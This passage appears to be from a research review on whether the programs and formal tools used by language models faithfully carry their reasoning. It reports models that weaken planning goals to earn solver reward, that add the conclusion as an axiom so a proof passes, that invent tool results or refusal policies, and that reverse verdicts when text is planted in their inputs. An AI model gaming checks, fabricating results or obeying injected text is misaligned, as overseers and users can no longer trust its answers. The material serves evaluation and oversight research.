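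All four specialised autoformalisers, which had 7 or 8 billion parameters, often corrected errors silently. Goedel, which handled correct steps best, silently corrected errors most often on the three hardest of the four datasets. Four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, did this much less often.

Cornish and colleagues see a tension between translating correct steps well and preserving mistakes. Part of this pattern may come from how they calculate the silent-correction rate. They divide by all inputs, including those for which an autoformaliser produced no usable statement, so a system that often fails has fewer chances to correct anything. Goedel failed least often of the four, so it had the most chances. The tension also seems avoidable, since the best general-purpose models rarely failed and still preserved more of the mistakes. But those models are far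 larger, so the comparison cannot show whether the tension comes from specialised training or small size.

None of these systems literally forced a proof through, because they wrote only the statements and left the proofs to the prover. But their developers had trained them to produce correct Lean, and Cornish and colleagues think silent correction is a likely side effect of that training.

The failures that the method detects are very likely real, because Lean checks each proof and refutation. A low failure rate would be weaker evidence that the autoformaliser preserves meaning, because one that turned every correct step into 0 = 0 and every wrong step into 0 = 1 would get a perfect score while discarding the content of the steps.

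### Plans that solve a different problem

*From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap in planning. The model describes a task in PDDL, a formal language for specifying the objects, the possible actions and the goal, and a conventional planner searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. If the request is to put block A on B and B on C, but the model writes only "A on B" as the goal, the planner will return a valid plan for an easier task.

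The researchers therefore counted both solvable and faithful specifications. A specification is solvable if the planner finds a plan for it. A solvable specification is also faithful if its goal, objects and actions match those of a reference version, which the researchers used only for evaluation. They worked mainly with Qwen2.5 7B on four kinds of task, such as stacking blocks and delivering packages.

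| Method | Solvable | Faithful | Unfaithful share of solvable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation only | 34.8% | 27.1% | 22.1% |
| Translation, then repair from solver messages | 49.8% | 37.5% | 24.7% |
| Training on solver success alone | 39.8% | 25.6% | 35.7% |
| Training in three roles | 70.8% | 66.3% | 6.4% |

Using solver messages to repair specifications raised solvability by 15.0 points but faithfulness by only 10.4. Repair was still worthwhile because it produced a larger number of faithful specifications than translation alone. However, it also produced more unfaithful ones that the planner accepted, and a user who knows only that a plan exists cannot tell whether its specification is faithful.

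Training on solver success alone comes closest to seeking a solution whether or not the specification is faithful to the task. The model writes the specification, so it can earn the reward by making the task easier. Weakened goals were the most common fault in this method's unfaithful specifications, at 38.4%. The share of faithful results fell from 27.1% to 25.6%, which is too small a drop to mean much, but the unfaithful share rose considerably.

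In the last method, one model learns to write specifications, predict whether the solver will succeed, and repair failures. Zhang and colleagues credit much of the improvement to the prediction role, called the Judge. This is a little puzzling, because the Judge learns only from solver outcomes, not from labels for faithfulness. The results without the Judge also seem to conflict. On block-stacking tasks with disguised names, one table lists 0% solved and another lists 13% solved faithfully. The low rate of unfaithful plans is encouraging, but the explanation for it needs more evidence.

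### Do models force proofs through?

Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, looked for this behaviour. They gave GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 303 logic problems, each with premises and a conclusion in English. The model had to write the premises as axioms in Lean (statements that Lean accepts without proof), write the conclusion as a theorem, and prove or disprove it. Lean checks the proof but accepts whatever axioms the model gives it, so a model could get any conclusion accepted by adding it as an axiom.

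When the models did everything in one pass, Lean accepted 87% to 99% of their code. To encourage unfaithful translations, Kim and colleagues also told the models which answer to prove, running each problem once for "true" and once for "false". A faithful translation should normally allow at most one of the two proofs. Another version added a hint that a literal translation might not be enough.

The models mostly reported failure instead of forcing a proof. In FOLIO, the larger of the two datasets, 64.5% of the conclusions were not true, so a model that doesn't force proofs should fail at least that often when told to prove them all true. GPT-5 reported failure in 65.7% of cases without the hint and 61.7% with it. The models gave 124 wrong answers in these one-pass tests. Another language model judged that 29 of them came from unfaithful translations, including 17 from tests with the hint.

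The other 95 wrong answers probably reflect faults in the datasets or in the judging, because a valid proof from faithful axioms cannot give a wrong answer unless the premises contradict each other. Kim and colleagues found seven FOLIO problems with contradictory premises. They also found a mistake that the judge had missed, in which DeepSeek-R1 translated "a design by Max" as a design that Max adores. Their finding of no systematic cheating therefore applies only to cases that their methods could detect.

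The results changed when the researchers split the work into two stages. The model first wrote the axioms and the theorem, then received them back with instructions to add a proof and change nothing else. GPT-5 added axioms in 107 of 909 runs. In 59 of the 105 cases the researchers analysed, it stated the conclusion as an axiom. This tended to happen after earlier proof attempts had failed. Ordinary software can catch added axioms by comparing the two versions.

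DeepSeek-R1 almost never changed the axioms at the second stage. It made its errors earlier, in the translation, when there was no previous version of the axioms to compare with. One problem states that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo and asks whether it won the most medals in the last summer Olympics. A proof needs a rule connecting the place to the event. DeepSeek-R1 instead translated the premise as if it already named the last summer Olympics, so the premise was identical to the conclusion and the correct answer, "true", followed trivially.

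GPT-5 translated the same premise correctly, failed to find a proof and added the conclusion as an axiom. Lean accepted the resulting proof, but GPT-5 still answered "uncertain" and acknowledged that the added axiom was not legitimate.

### When the reply reverses the verdict

A model that is free to reject a bad proof, as GPT-5 did, can also contradict a good one. Huang and Deng tested this by giving models a correct formula and verdict and examining only the reply. They used five open models with 8 to 20 billion parameters and formulas of 8 or 10 variables. Each model received the question, the formula, the certified verdict and the rule for interpreting it, and had to write an explanation that ended with the verdict and the conclusion.

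Under neutral conditions, the models reported the result correctly except for four errors by Llama 3.1 8B, out of 240 cases. Huang and Deng then planted misleading text either inside the formula or in a note beside the verdict, as an attacker might do if the system took material from documents or websites. They ran 480 trials this way and another 480 in which the instructions also warned the model that the formula and notes were untrusted and that the verdict took priority. The table shows how often the reply gave the opposite of the correct conclusion.

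| Model | Without the warning | With the warning |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B | 91% | 26% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 81% | 14% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54% | 24% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 53% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 28% | 1% |
| All | 61% | 14% |

The warning helped every model, but text written specifically to defeat it raised the overall rate from 14% to as much as 43%.

In more than half of the reversed replies, the model restated the verdict correctly and then drew the opposite conclusion. In the alarm example, such a reply might say that the correct formula is satisfiable and that the alarm must therefore be sounding. Huang and Deng call these failures stealthy because software that only checks whether the reply repeats the verdict would miss them. The warning reduced their number, but their share of reversals only fell from 57% to 53%.

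A model that resisted one kind of pressure could still give in to another. In a separate test, when a user insisted that the opposite answer was right, Llama 3.1 8B contradicted the verdict in 62% of cases. The gpt-oss-20B model never did, although planted text misled it more often than any other model.

The study left out the strongest current models, so these percentages should not be applied to them. Recent models can be much more resistant, as Zhou and colleagues found with AgentDojo's Slack attacks. Any model that writes the conclusion has the same structural problem, but how often it leads to a wrong reply varies greatly.

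### Computing the conclusion instead

The remedy that Huang and Deng propose is to have ordinary software derive the conclusion from the verdict. For the alarm question, it needs only two rules:

```
unsat → "It follows that the alarm is sounding."
sat   → "It does not follow that the alarm is sounding."
```

The model may still write an explanation but no longer determines the answer. Huang and Deng also prove that software can catch every reversed conclusion only if it can work out the correct conclusion from the verdict. Software that can do this could print the conclusion itself instead of checking the model's.

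This method requires a fixed rule for turning the result into the answer. It works for the board problem, where the software can print the 6 that the program returned, but not for a request for advice based on a table of results. Even a short result may need interpretation. In an example from Pan and colleagues, a solver assigns 1 to a convertible, 2 to a tractor and 3 to a minivan, and the reply should be that the convertible is the oldest. The numbers alone do not show whether 1 means oldest or newest, so a rule can produce the right reply only if someone has recorded what the numbers mean.

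Removing the model from the last step also means it can't flag a faulty result. A system with fixed rules would have reported GPT-5's medal proof as a success despite the added axiom. It would also print the wrong answer from the second alarm formula every time. Computing the conclusion sets n to 1 in the formula for a right answer, so whether the answer is right depends entirely on f.

### Ignored results and runs that never happened

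Models also sometimes contradict a tool's correct result when nobody is attacking them. *When to Trust Tools?* (2026) examined models that combine written reasoning with tools to solve mathematics problems. Sometimes the tool returned the correct result, but the model kept to its own conflicting reasoning and gave a wrong answer. These cases made up at least 15% of the errors for each of four models on each of four datasets. If a model gets 20% of its answers wrong, that is at least 3% of all its answers. The paper also warns against always accepting a tool's output, since a program can be wrong too.

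Sometimes the model has no result to report. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi and Kenzhebayev (2026) used 1,024 test items to make models call a tool that was certain to return nothing usable. They counted a reply as dishonest if the model stated a value that the tool had not supplied or declined by citing an invented policy or limitation. By this definition, 14.10% of replies were dishonest under typical instructions for a deployed system, and 24.67% were dishonest under the standard instructions of CrewAI, a framework for building agents. None of the nine frameworks they audited included instructions for what the model should do when a tool fails.

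Adding one sentence that required the model to state whether the retrieval had succeeded or failed before answering reduced the rate from 14.10% to 0.87%. The model writes this status line itself, so the line encourages honesty but is not an independent check. Where the surrounding software can detect the failure, it could write the line instead.

A reply may also describe a run that never took place. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) looked for fabricated tool use among the failed runs of 13 models and found rates from 0% to 42.5%. The harness caused much of this. In 462 of 469 failed runs in which proprietary models had called no tool, the model wrote a request for an action and a final answer in the same text. The harness gave priority to the final answer and ended the session before carrying out the action, so the answer contained the result the model expected.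 With a different interface, the share of runs in which Qwen2.5 14B actually called a tool rose from 61% to 93.5%. The fabrication rates therefore depend on the harness as well as the model, and a better harness can prevent many of these cases.

In *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*, Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026) re-examined an earlier set of test results and found that some of the recorded solutions described running code that did not appear to have run. The earlier evaluation had scored only the final answers, so it had counted these solutions as ordinary calculation errors.

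In their own test of 436 atmospheric science problems, Ran and colleagues required each model to submit a Python function, which the software ran to get the number for grading. As in the remedy for reversed verdicts, the model's prose could not change the answer. They found that fabricated execution was rare and occurred only in smaller models. Some problems require repeated substitution until the answer settles. Models that answered in prose often stopped after one round or just wrote that more rounds were necessary, whereas a program can carry out all of them.

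In everyday use, the corresponding check is an execution log, in which the surrounding software records each program it ran and what the program returned. If a reply mentions a calculation that has no entry in the log, that system did not run it. If a reply gives 7 where the log has 6, the model changed the result. The log has to come from the software that ran the program, because output that appears only in the model's reply may be invented.

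## What a readable program leaves hidden

An execution log can show which program ran and what it returned. But some programs call neural networks as they run, and the log can record only those networks' outputs, not how the networks computed them. The log also doesn't show why the model wrote that program instead of another.

### Neural calls in a three-line program

Nobody can write exact rules for recognising a muffin, so a program that answers questions about pictures needs a neural network to recognise objects. Fu and colleagues do not count raw perception as code, although code can use its results.

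Surís, Menon and Vondrick (2023), in *ViperGPT*, gave Codex a list of Python functions for working with images, most of which call a vision model that already exists. Codex writes a program that uses these functions, and the ordinary Python interpreter runs it. One question shows a picture of children and muffins and asks how many muffins each child can have for it to be fair. Slightly simplified, the program is:

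```
muffins = image.find("muffin")
kids = image.find("kid")
return len(muffins) // len(kids)
```

The function `len` counts the items in a list, and `//` divides and drops any remainder.

| Part of the program | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| `image.find("muffin")` | A list of 8 image regions | GLIP, a neural object detector |
| `image.find("kid")` | A list of 2 image regions | GLIP |
| `len(muffins)` | 8 | Fixed rule |
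| `len(kids)` | 2 | Fixed rule |
| `len(muffins) // len(kids)` | 4 | Fixed rule |

Suppose a program uses GLIP to find the muffins and children in an image, then divides the number of muffins by the number of children, rounding down. With 8 muffins and 2 children, the correct answer is 4. If GLIP misses a muffin, Python correctly counts the 7 regions it received and returns 3. If GLIP detects a doll as a third child, the answer is 2. Neither mistake produces an error message. If GLIP detects a ninth muffin that isn't there, even the answer stays the same, since 9 // 2 is also 4.

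The earlier formula for a system with an interpreter therefore needs another term. If v stands for the values that the neural calls return, the probability of answer y is

```
p(y | x, image) = Σ_z p(z | x) · Σ_v p(v | z, image) · 1[exec(z, v) = y]
```

A reader cannot predict from the program which regions a detector will return, even if it always returns the same ones for the same picture, because its learned parameters determine them. Codex can't predict them either, because it receives only each function's name, its input and output types, a description and some examples. Developers can therefore install a better detector without changing anything else. The same program can then give a different answer for the same picture, so a useful log would have to record which version of each network ran.

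Surís and colleagues say that their approach "guarantees faithfulness by construction". It is faithful in the sense that the written steps produce the answer, but this doesn't guarantee that `find("kid")` finds the children.

A person can still check much of the work. `find` returns regions of the picture, so anyone can look at them and count the muffins. Other calls are harder to check. To pick out a drink without alcohol, one ViperGPT program has a vision model name each drink and then asks GPT-3, a language model, whether that drink contains alcohol. Checking GPT-3's reply requires knowledge that is in neither the picture nor the program. Another program finds the names of two skyscrapers and returns whatever GPT-3 writes about the competition between them, so its code is readable but explains almost nothing about the answer.

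The programs improved accuracy. On RefCOCO, which tests whether a model can find the object a phrase describes, GLIP alone scored 55.0% and ViperGPT scored 72.0%. These results are old, and models trained for the task scored up to 94.0% even at the time. The overall scores don't show how many of the remaining errors came from the programs and how many from the vision models.

### When a model replaces the interpreter

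*Chain of Code* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model in place of the interpreter for lines that Python cannot run. In one example, the model must count the fruits among an orange, a violin, two peaches, an apple, a pepper and three plums. It writes a loop that calls an undefined function, `is_fruit`, on each item.

The software runs the program one line at a time:

1. Python tries to run the line. If it succeeds, the software saves the new values of the variables.
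2. If Python reports an error, a language model receives the question, the earlier lines and the history of the variables, and writes the values it expects the line to produce.
3. The software saves those values, and Python tries the next line.

Python therefore handles the loop and the addition, while the language model decides which items are fruit. The result is 1 + 2 + 1 + 3 = 7, which leaves out the pepper. A botanist would count the pepper and get 8. In an ordinary program, a reader could open the definition of `is_fruit` to see which meaning of "fruit" applies, but this program doesn't define it.

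This method makes code useful for answering questions that no ordinary program could, such as how many remarks in a text are sarcastic. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 difficult tasks, it scored 84%, about 12 percentage points more than chain of thought.

However, it gives up two protections that an interpreter provides. The language model takes over after any error, not only when a function is missing. In the board problem, the line that divides by zero would stop an ordinary Python program, but here the language model would make up a plausible value and the program would continue. The language model also receives the original question, so it could work out the answer directly and write values to match.

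In their examples, Li and colleagues use one colour for the lines that Python ran and another for the lines that the model simulated. An execution log could similarly label each value by whether Python or the model produced it. A reader would then know that the model had rejected the pepper, but would still not know why.

### Do modules do what their names suggest?

ViperGPT's programs use pretrained vision models, whereas the modules in the neural module networks of Andreas and colleagues are trained together, mainly on whether the final answer is right. In *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020) tested whether modules trained this way do what their names suggest.

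Their main test used NLVR2, in which a system has to decide whether a sentence correctly describes two photographs. For "All the dogs are black", the program is:

```
equal(count(find[dogs]), count(filter[black](find[dogs])))
```

The program should find all the dogs, keep the black ones and compare the two counts. In one case, the system correctly answered "false" even though `find[dogs]` had missed one of the dogs. Subramanian and colleagues explain that `find` was doing some of the filtering meant for `filter`.

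To measure how common this was, the researchers gave the system correct programs, so that any fault had to lie in the modules. Experts drew boxes around the objects each module should have selected in 536 examples, and the modules' choices were scored against these boxes using F1. The highest possible score was 0.89 because the software that proposed candidate boxes had missed some objects.

| Version | Correct answers | Module F1 |
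|---|---|---|
| Flexible `count` | 71.2% | 0.11 |
| `count` only adds up probabilities | 68.4% | 0.28 |
| Restricted `count` | 69.6% | 0.28 |
| Restricted `count`, words in isolation | 67.3% | 0.33 |
| Restricted `count`, trained `find` and `filter` | 69.6% | 0.36 |
| Restricted `count`, both changes | 68.7% | 0.47 |

The most accurate version had by far the least faithful modules. Its `count` module could use the visual features of the photographs, so it could learn to do the other modules' work. In one example, it gave the right count, three, although `find` had assigned meaningless probabilities to most of the boxes. In the restricted version, `count` receives only the probabilities from the previous module and information about how much the boxes overlap, so it can count correctly only if the earlier modules have selected the right objects.

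The other changes addressed `find` and `filter` directly. In "red car", the vector for "car" also carries information about "red", so `find[car]` may learn to find only red cars, which makes `filter[red]` redundant. The researchers prevented this by hiding from each module the words it was not supposed to use. They also trained `find` and `filter` in advance on pictures with labelled objects.

Together, these changes raised F1 from 0.11 to 0.47 and lowered accuracy by only 2.5 points. This is a large improvement, but the new F1 is still only about half the maximum. The score also depended heavily on the object. In the best version, `find` scored 0.71 for dogs but 0.05 for safety pins, so the same function name can be fairly reliable in one program and almost meaningless in another.

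On DROP, a set of questions about written passages, improving faithfulness didn't always reduce accuracy. Extra training on what some modules should return improved the faithfulness score from 11.2 to 6.5 (lower is better), and the answer score rose slightly, from 65.3 to 65.7. The `extract-answer` module let the system skip all the other steps and pick an answer straight from the passage. When the system learned its programs from answers alone, removing this module improved faithfulness from 9.5 to 6.9 but lowered the answer score from 63.5 to 60.8.

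It is less clear whether faithful modules handle new kinds of question better. On NLVR2, the least faithful version tended to do best on programs unlike those in training. On DROP, Subramanian and colleagues trained a system on questions about maximums and tested it on questions about minimums. Extra training for the modules raised its score from 32.3 to 78.3.

These experiments offer some support for ViperGPT's design. Its `find` receives the word "muffin" but not the rest of the question, and its `len` has no access to the picture, so neither can do the other's task. Chain of Code lacks this separation because its language model receives the whole question and all the earlier steps.

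### Right labels from wrong concepts

Even a network with only one task can learn the wrong meaning for a name. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) reviews research on systems in which a network recognises concepts in an image and fixed rules turn them into a decision. Developers usually train these systems on the final decisions, because labelling every concept is expensive. A system trained this way can learn to make the right decisions from the wrong concepts, which is called a reasoning shortcut.

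Suppose the system has to add two handwritten digits, and its only training examples are 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. A network that reads every digit correctly fits both examples, but so does one that reads 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4, because 3 + 6 is 9 and 1 + 4 is 5. The second network would read 2 + 5 as 4 + 6 and answer 10. Adding 2 + 5 = 7 to the training examples would expose the mistake.

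More examples do not always help. Marconato and colleagues describe a self-driving car with this rule:

```
pedestrian ∨ red_light ⇔ stop
```

If the network consistently labels pedestrians as red lights, the car still stops every time it should. The rule stops the car for either one, so no number of examples labelled only "stop" or "go" can reveal the mix-up. The mix-up becomes dangerous when someone adds another rule, such as one that lets the car proceed in an emergency if there is no pedestrian. In an emergency, the car would then drive on even with a pedestrian in front of it, because the network has labelled the pedestrian as a red light.

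In this example the rule is right but the values it receives are wrong, whereas a spurious program applies the wrong rule. Neither a more careful reading of the rule nor a formal proof would help. A verifier might prove that the car always stops when `pedestrian` is true, but the proof wouldn't show that `pedestrian` is true whenever someone is on the road.

Marconato, Vergari and colleagues had already concluded in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023) that such shortcuts cast doubt on how trustworthy and interpretable these systems are. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (2025) adds that unclear concepts make it harder to debug a system or correct it by hand. For example, if someone sets `red_light` to false because the light is green, the car may stop reacting to the pedestrian in front of it.

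The most direct remedy is to label some of the concepts, much as Subramanian and colleagues did for `find` and `filter`. Another is to train the network on several tasks, at least one of which treats pedestrians and red lights differently. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) instead uses prototypes, which are typical examples of each concept. Finding a remedy that works well without many extra labels is still an open problem.

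### Why the model chose this program

Even a program without neural calls doesn't show why the model chose it, because the model made that choice in its hidden activations. This matters more when there are several reasonable programs. Suppose someone asks what a typical employee at a small firm earns, and the five salaries are 30,000, 32,000, 35,000, 38,000 and 215,000. Either of these lines would run without error:

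```
return mean(salaries)
return median(salaries)
```

The first line returns 70,000 and the second returns 35,000. The model might write the second line because one very high salary distorts the mean, or because the user hinted that they wanted a low figure, and the line would be the same in either case.

A chain of thought before the program may give a reason, but not necessarily the real one, as *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) also notes.

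A model may also write no reasoning at all. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links this ability to pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and reports that models that predict text better also reason better without writing anything down.

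If a model can do more of a calculation in its hidden activations, programs become more valuable in one way, because the model still has to write a program before an interpreter can run it, however little else it writes. But the model can also leave more of the calculation out of the program.

### When the reasons matter

For a one-off calculation, the model's reasons for writing the program as it did often don't matter. The correct board program satisfies both equations in its specification for every total and difference, and would do so even if the model had copied the formula from a similar problem without understanding it. Explaining the model's reasons would add nothing to the proof, and a misleading explanation could distract from it.

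One can make a similar case for the salary question. A reader who knows the difference between a mean and a median can decide which one suits the purpose, or run both, without knowing why the model chose the one it did. People often judge a stranger's calculation this way.

The argument is weaker when a model makes many such choices. Suppose it writes a hundred reports and always picks whichever method gives the lower figure. Each program might be defensible, but the reports together would be biased. Knowing the model's reasons would reveal the problem immediately. Without them, someone could still find it by running the alternative methods for many of the reports and checking whether the figures all differ in the same direction, but they would have to think of doing this and know which alternatives are reasonable.

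Reasons matter most when an agent takes a long series of actions, because the programs it has written so far do not determine what it will do next. Suppose an agent that manages a server runs this line:

```
delete("backup_may")
```

An agent that writes a line deleting a backup folder may have confirmed that a newer backup exists, or it may have mistaken the folder for temporary files. The line has the same effect either way, but only the mistake is a reason to stop the agent, because it could go on to delete other backups.

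AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) points out that the potential harm from an agent's mistakes grows with its access and the stakes of its task. Knowing an agent's reasons also helps after something has gone wrong. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) includes understanding past incidents in its definition of oversight. Clearer folder names might prevent a repeat if the agent deleted the folder because it mistook it for temporary files, but they would not if it knew what the folder was and deleted it to free up space.

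Some evidence suggests that written reasoning, though imperfect, helps with this. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that monitoring a model's chain of thought worked far better than monitoring only its actions and final outputs. A program is one of those actions, so this is a reason to keep the written reasoning as well as the code.

Sometimes the agent can put its reason into the program:

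```
if matches("backup_june", "server_files"):
    delete("backup_may")
```

If `matches` is ordinary code that compares the newer backup with the files on the server, the interpreter checks the condition before it deletes anything, and the reader no longer has to trust the agent's conclusion that a good backup exists. This works only for conditions that ordinary code can test. If `matches` used a language model to decide whether the backup looked complete, the deletion would again depend on a neural network's judgement.

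## What people find when they inspect generated programs

A readable program helps only if someone inspects it and notices what is wrong. There are several ways to inspect a program, and the faulty board program, which ends with `return total / 2 + diff` and returns 7, shows what each can reveal.

| What a person can do | What it reveals in the faulty program |
|---|---|
| Read the code | The last line adds the whole difference to half the total, but it should add only half the difference. |
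| Look at intermediate values | `short` is 4 and the result is 7, which add up to 11 instead of 10. |
| Change a value and run it again | With a difference of 10, the program returns 15, which is more than both boards together. |
| Compare it with another version | Only the last line differs from the correct program. |

All of these depend on the person having some idea of what a correct program would do. That is easy with two boards, but much harder with the database queries and business analyses that researchers have also tested people on.

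### Database queries explained step by step

*SQLucid* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes an interface for people who want to query a database but don't know SQL. A model writes the query, and the interface explains it in numbered steps. For the cheapest flight from Los Angeles to Honolulu, the steps are to take the table of flights, keep those on that route, and return the lowest price.

Clicking on a step shows the data at that point. Clicking on the second step, for example, lists the remaining flights. The software produces this list by combining the step with all the earlier ones into a temporary query and running it on the full database. Pointing at the name of a table or column highlights it in the database. If a step is wrong, the user can rewrite it in plain English, and a model changes only that part of the query.

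Fixed rules translate each part of the SQL into English, so the explanations describe the query that actually runs, which a language model's explanation might not do.

Tian and colleagues tested the interface on 30 university students, half of whom had never used SQL. Each student also used two earlier tools: MISP, which asks multiple-choice questions about the query, and DIY, which lets users correct parts of it from drop-down menus. The students had ten minutes to attempt eight tasks with each tool.

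| Tool | Tasks completed | Completed tasks that were correct | Average confidence (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MISP | 3.0 | 56% | 3.79 |
| DIY | 5.4 | 67% | 5.29 |
| SQLucid | 6.6 | 85% | 6.42 |

With SQLucid, the model's first query was correct for 48% of the tasks, and the students correctly completed about 5.6 of the eight tasks, or 70%. This is a large improvement, but smaller than the one from 48% to 85% that Tian and colleagues describe, because the 85% counts only the tasks that the students completed. The students were very confident in their answers, although 15% of the ones they submitted were wrong.

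SQLucid seems to have helped everyone by a similar amount, although the paper suggests that it narrows the gap between beginners and experts. Students who had never used SQL solved 5.4 tasks with it, compared with 5.9 for the five experts, and the gap was also about half a task with the other two tools.

In a smaller study with eight people, accuracy on completed tasks was 81.6% with the written steps alone. Adding the highlighting and intermediate results raised this only to 84.3%, but people completed 6.4 tasks instead of 4.9. These features seem to have saved time more than they prevented mistakes.

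The paper's first author, who was familiar with the tool, still got only 89 of 100 tasks right. Five of the failures came from misunderstandings, such as a query for citizens of "French" when the database listed the country as "France".

### Explanations that leave out the mistake

*INTELLIEXPLAIN* (Yan, LaToza and Yao, 2024) hides the code from the user completely. It runs the program and shows the user the results with a short explanation written by GPT-3.5. The explanation is a new question that the query would answer if the program is a database query, or a brief description of the method if it is a Python program. The user says what is wrong in plain English, and the model tries again.

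In one example, the user wanted to know how many left-handed winners had played in a tennis championship. The model's query also required that the loser not be left-handed. The restated question ended with "but their opponents were not left-handed", so the user could spot the extra condition without knowing SQL.

Ten students with little or no programming experience used this system, and ten others used ordinary GPT-3.5. Yan and colleagues chose only tasks for which the model's first program was wrong.

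| Task | Ordinary chat | IntelliExplain |
|---|---|---|
| Database queries solved | 10.33% | 21.86% |
| Python programs solved | 26.44% | 51.75% |

IntelliExplain users succeeded about twice as often as the other group on both kinds of task, and they took less time. Besides getting explanations, they saw the real results of running the program, which the other group did not. Students in the other group often asked GPT-3.5 to simulate a run, and it sometimes invented a result that matched the expected answer. On the Python tasks, seven of the ten IntelliExplain users looked at the results first and used the explanation mainly when a test had failed. Some of the improvement therefore probably came from the interpreter rather than the explanations.

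Even with IntelliExplain, people failed to repair more than three quarters of the queries. One reason is that a short explanation can be accurate and still leave out the mistake. Yan and colleagues checked the first explanation for each task and found that all 20 described the code accurately, but the error was visible in only five of the ten explanations for queries and seven of the ten for Python programs. The same could happen with the boards, because "This program calculates the longer board from the total and the difference" describes both the correct program and the one that returns 7.

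The students using ordinary chat often asked for line-by-line explanations, which include more detail, but half of them said afterwards that these were too long or complicated. SQLucid partly avoids this problem by letting users read a short step and then look at the data that step produced.

An explanation may also be completely wrong. *Decodable but Not Faithful* (Ananthula and Kumarappan, 2026) describes a model that was given code for selection sort, which puts a list in order. The model correctly labelled the code's running time as proportional to the square of the list's length, but its explanation was "Computes the sum of a list with a single pass", which is a different algorithm with a different running time. Across the examples reviewed in the paper, only about 18% of the explanations gave the correct running time, less than the 33% expected from guessing among three options.

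Ananthula and Kumarappan deliberately trained a small GPT-2 on explanations that didn't match the code, so their result doesn't show that current models often make the same mistake. It does show that correct labels and fluent writing are not evidence that an explanation describes the right program. Someone who can't read the code has to rely on other evidence, such as the results of running it.

### Business users looking for flaws

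In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, Virk and Liu (2025) asked ten business professionals, mostly in marketing and sales, to find flaws in eight analyses of sales data from an imaginary television company. People may miss mistakes because they trust the model too much or don't try very hard, so the study was designed to reduce both problems. Each task included a warning that the AI often made mistakes, and participants first had to describe its method in their own words. They earned $8, with a $6 bonus for the three who did best.

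The participants saw explanations of the analyses, not the code. Virk and Liu checked the explanations and corrected them where necessary, so the participants did not face the kind of mismatch that Ananthula and Kumarappan describe.

Participants did not detect any flaw consistently, and each of them missed some that could have led to bad decisions. Many of these flaws could be spotted without technical knowledge. One analysis was supposed to find the best price between $800 and $1,200 but tested only $1,000, and only five of the ten participants noticed. Most also overlooked that an analysis of sudden sales peaks had ignored seasonal effects, a basic consideration in marketing. Participants were better at criticising what the explanation contained than at noticing what was missing.

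Together, the participants identified 79 flaws, nearly three quarters of which involved technical content. But different people noticed different flaws, so one person's approval was not a reliable check.

Virk and Liu then recruited 18 more people and divided the explanations into separate steps. In this format, eight of nine people noticed that the pricing analysis had tested only one price. This is encouraging, but the groups were small, and chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in seven. The new format made no substantial difference for the other flaws.

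When people also saw two alternatives to each of the AI's decisions, only four of nine noticed the pricing flaw, perhaps because the technical alternatives distracted them from a simple mistake. But on four of the other tasks, the people who saw alternatives found the most flaws, even though those flaws had little to do with the alternatives. Extra information may encourage people to think more carefully in some cases and overwhelm them in others.

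Llama 3.1 70B produced the analyses. A current model would probably make fewer mistakes, but that would not make people any better at finding the ones that remain.

### More code than people can review

Professional programmers can read the code, and they routinely compare versions. In a pull request, where a programmer proposes a change, software shows the old and new lines side by side for a colleague to review. This is one of the best ways to inspect a program, but it takes time, and AI has greatly increased the number of changes to review.

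*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose management had asked them to double their output with AI. Between early 2025 and April 2026, pull requests per active developer rose from an average of 21.2 a month to 44.3. By the end, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI.

The number of pull requests roughly tripled, but the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The typical pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61. The company coped mainly by having AI do more of the reviewing.

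| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| At least one AI review | About 19% | About 84% |
| A review with a written human comment | About 39% | About 21% |

Human reviewers approved about half of all pull requests without comment, both before and after. A reviewer who approves without comment may have read the code and found nothing to criticise. But the typical reviewer commented on about as many pull requests as before and approved twice as many without comment, which suggests that reviewers lacked time for the extra work.

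Reviewers did not seem to be more lenient with AI-written code. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month and adjusted for size, those labelled as AI-written were about as likely to get a human review. They received about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to final acceptance.

The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. One explanation is that AI reviewers and automated tests caught the serious mistakes, so reducing human review did little harm. Another is that the remaining mistakes were the kind that don't lead a team to reverse a change. A program can contain a security hole for years, or gradually become harder to modify, without anyone reversing a change. He and colleagues therefore treat their results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but do not rule out slower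 or less visible damage.

Other evidence on whether AI-written code is harder to work with is mixed. He and colleagues cite a controlled experiment by Borg and others in which developers had no more trouble extending code that someone else had written with AI than code written without it. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, cite randomized experiments by Shen and Tamkin on developers learning a new programming library. Using AI made them worse at understanding concepts, reading code and finding bugs, and saved them little time on average. These results are compatible because code may be readable even if the person who asked for it learned less.

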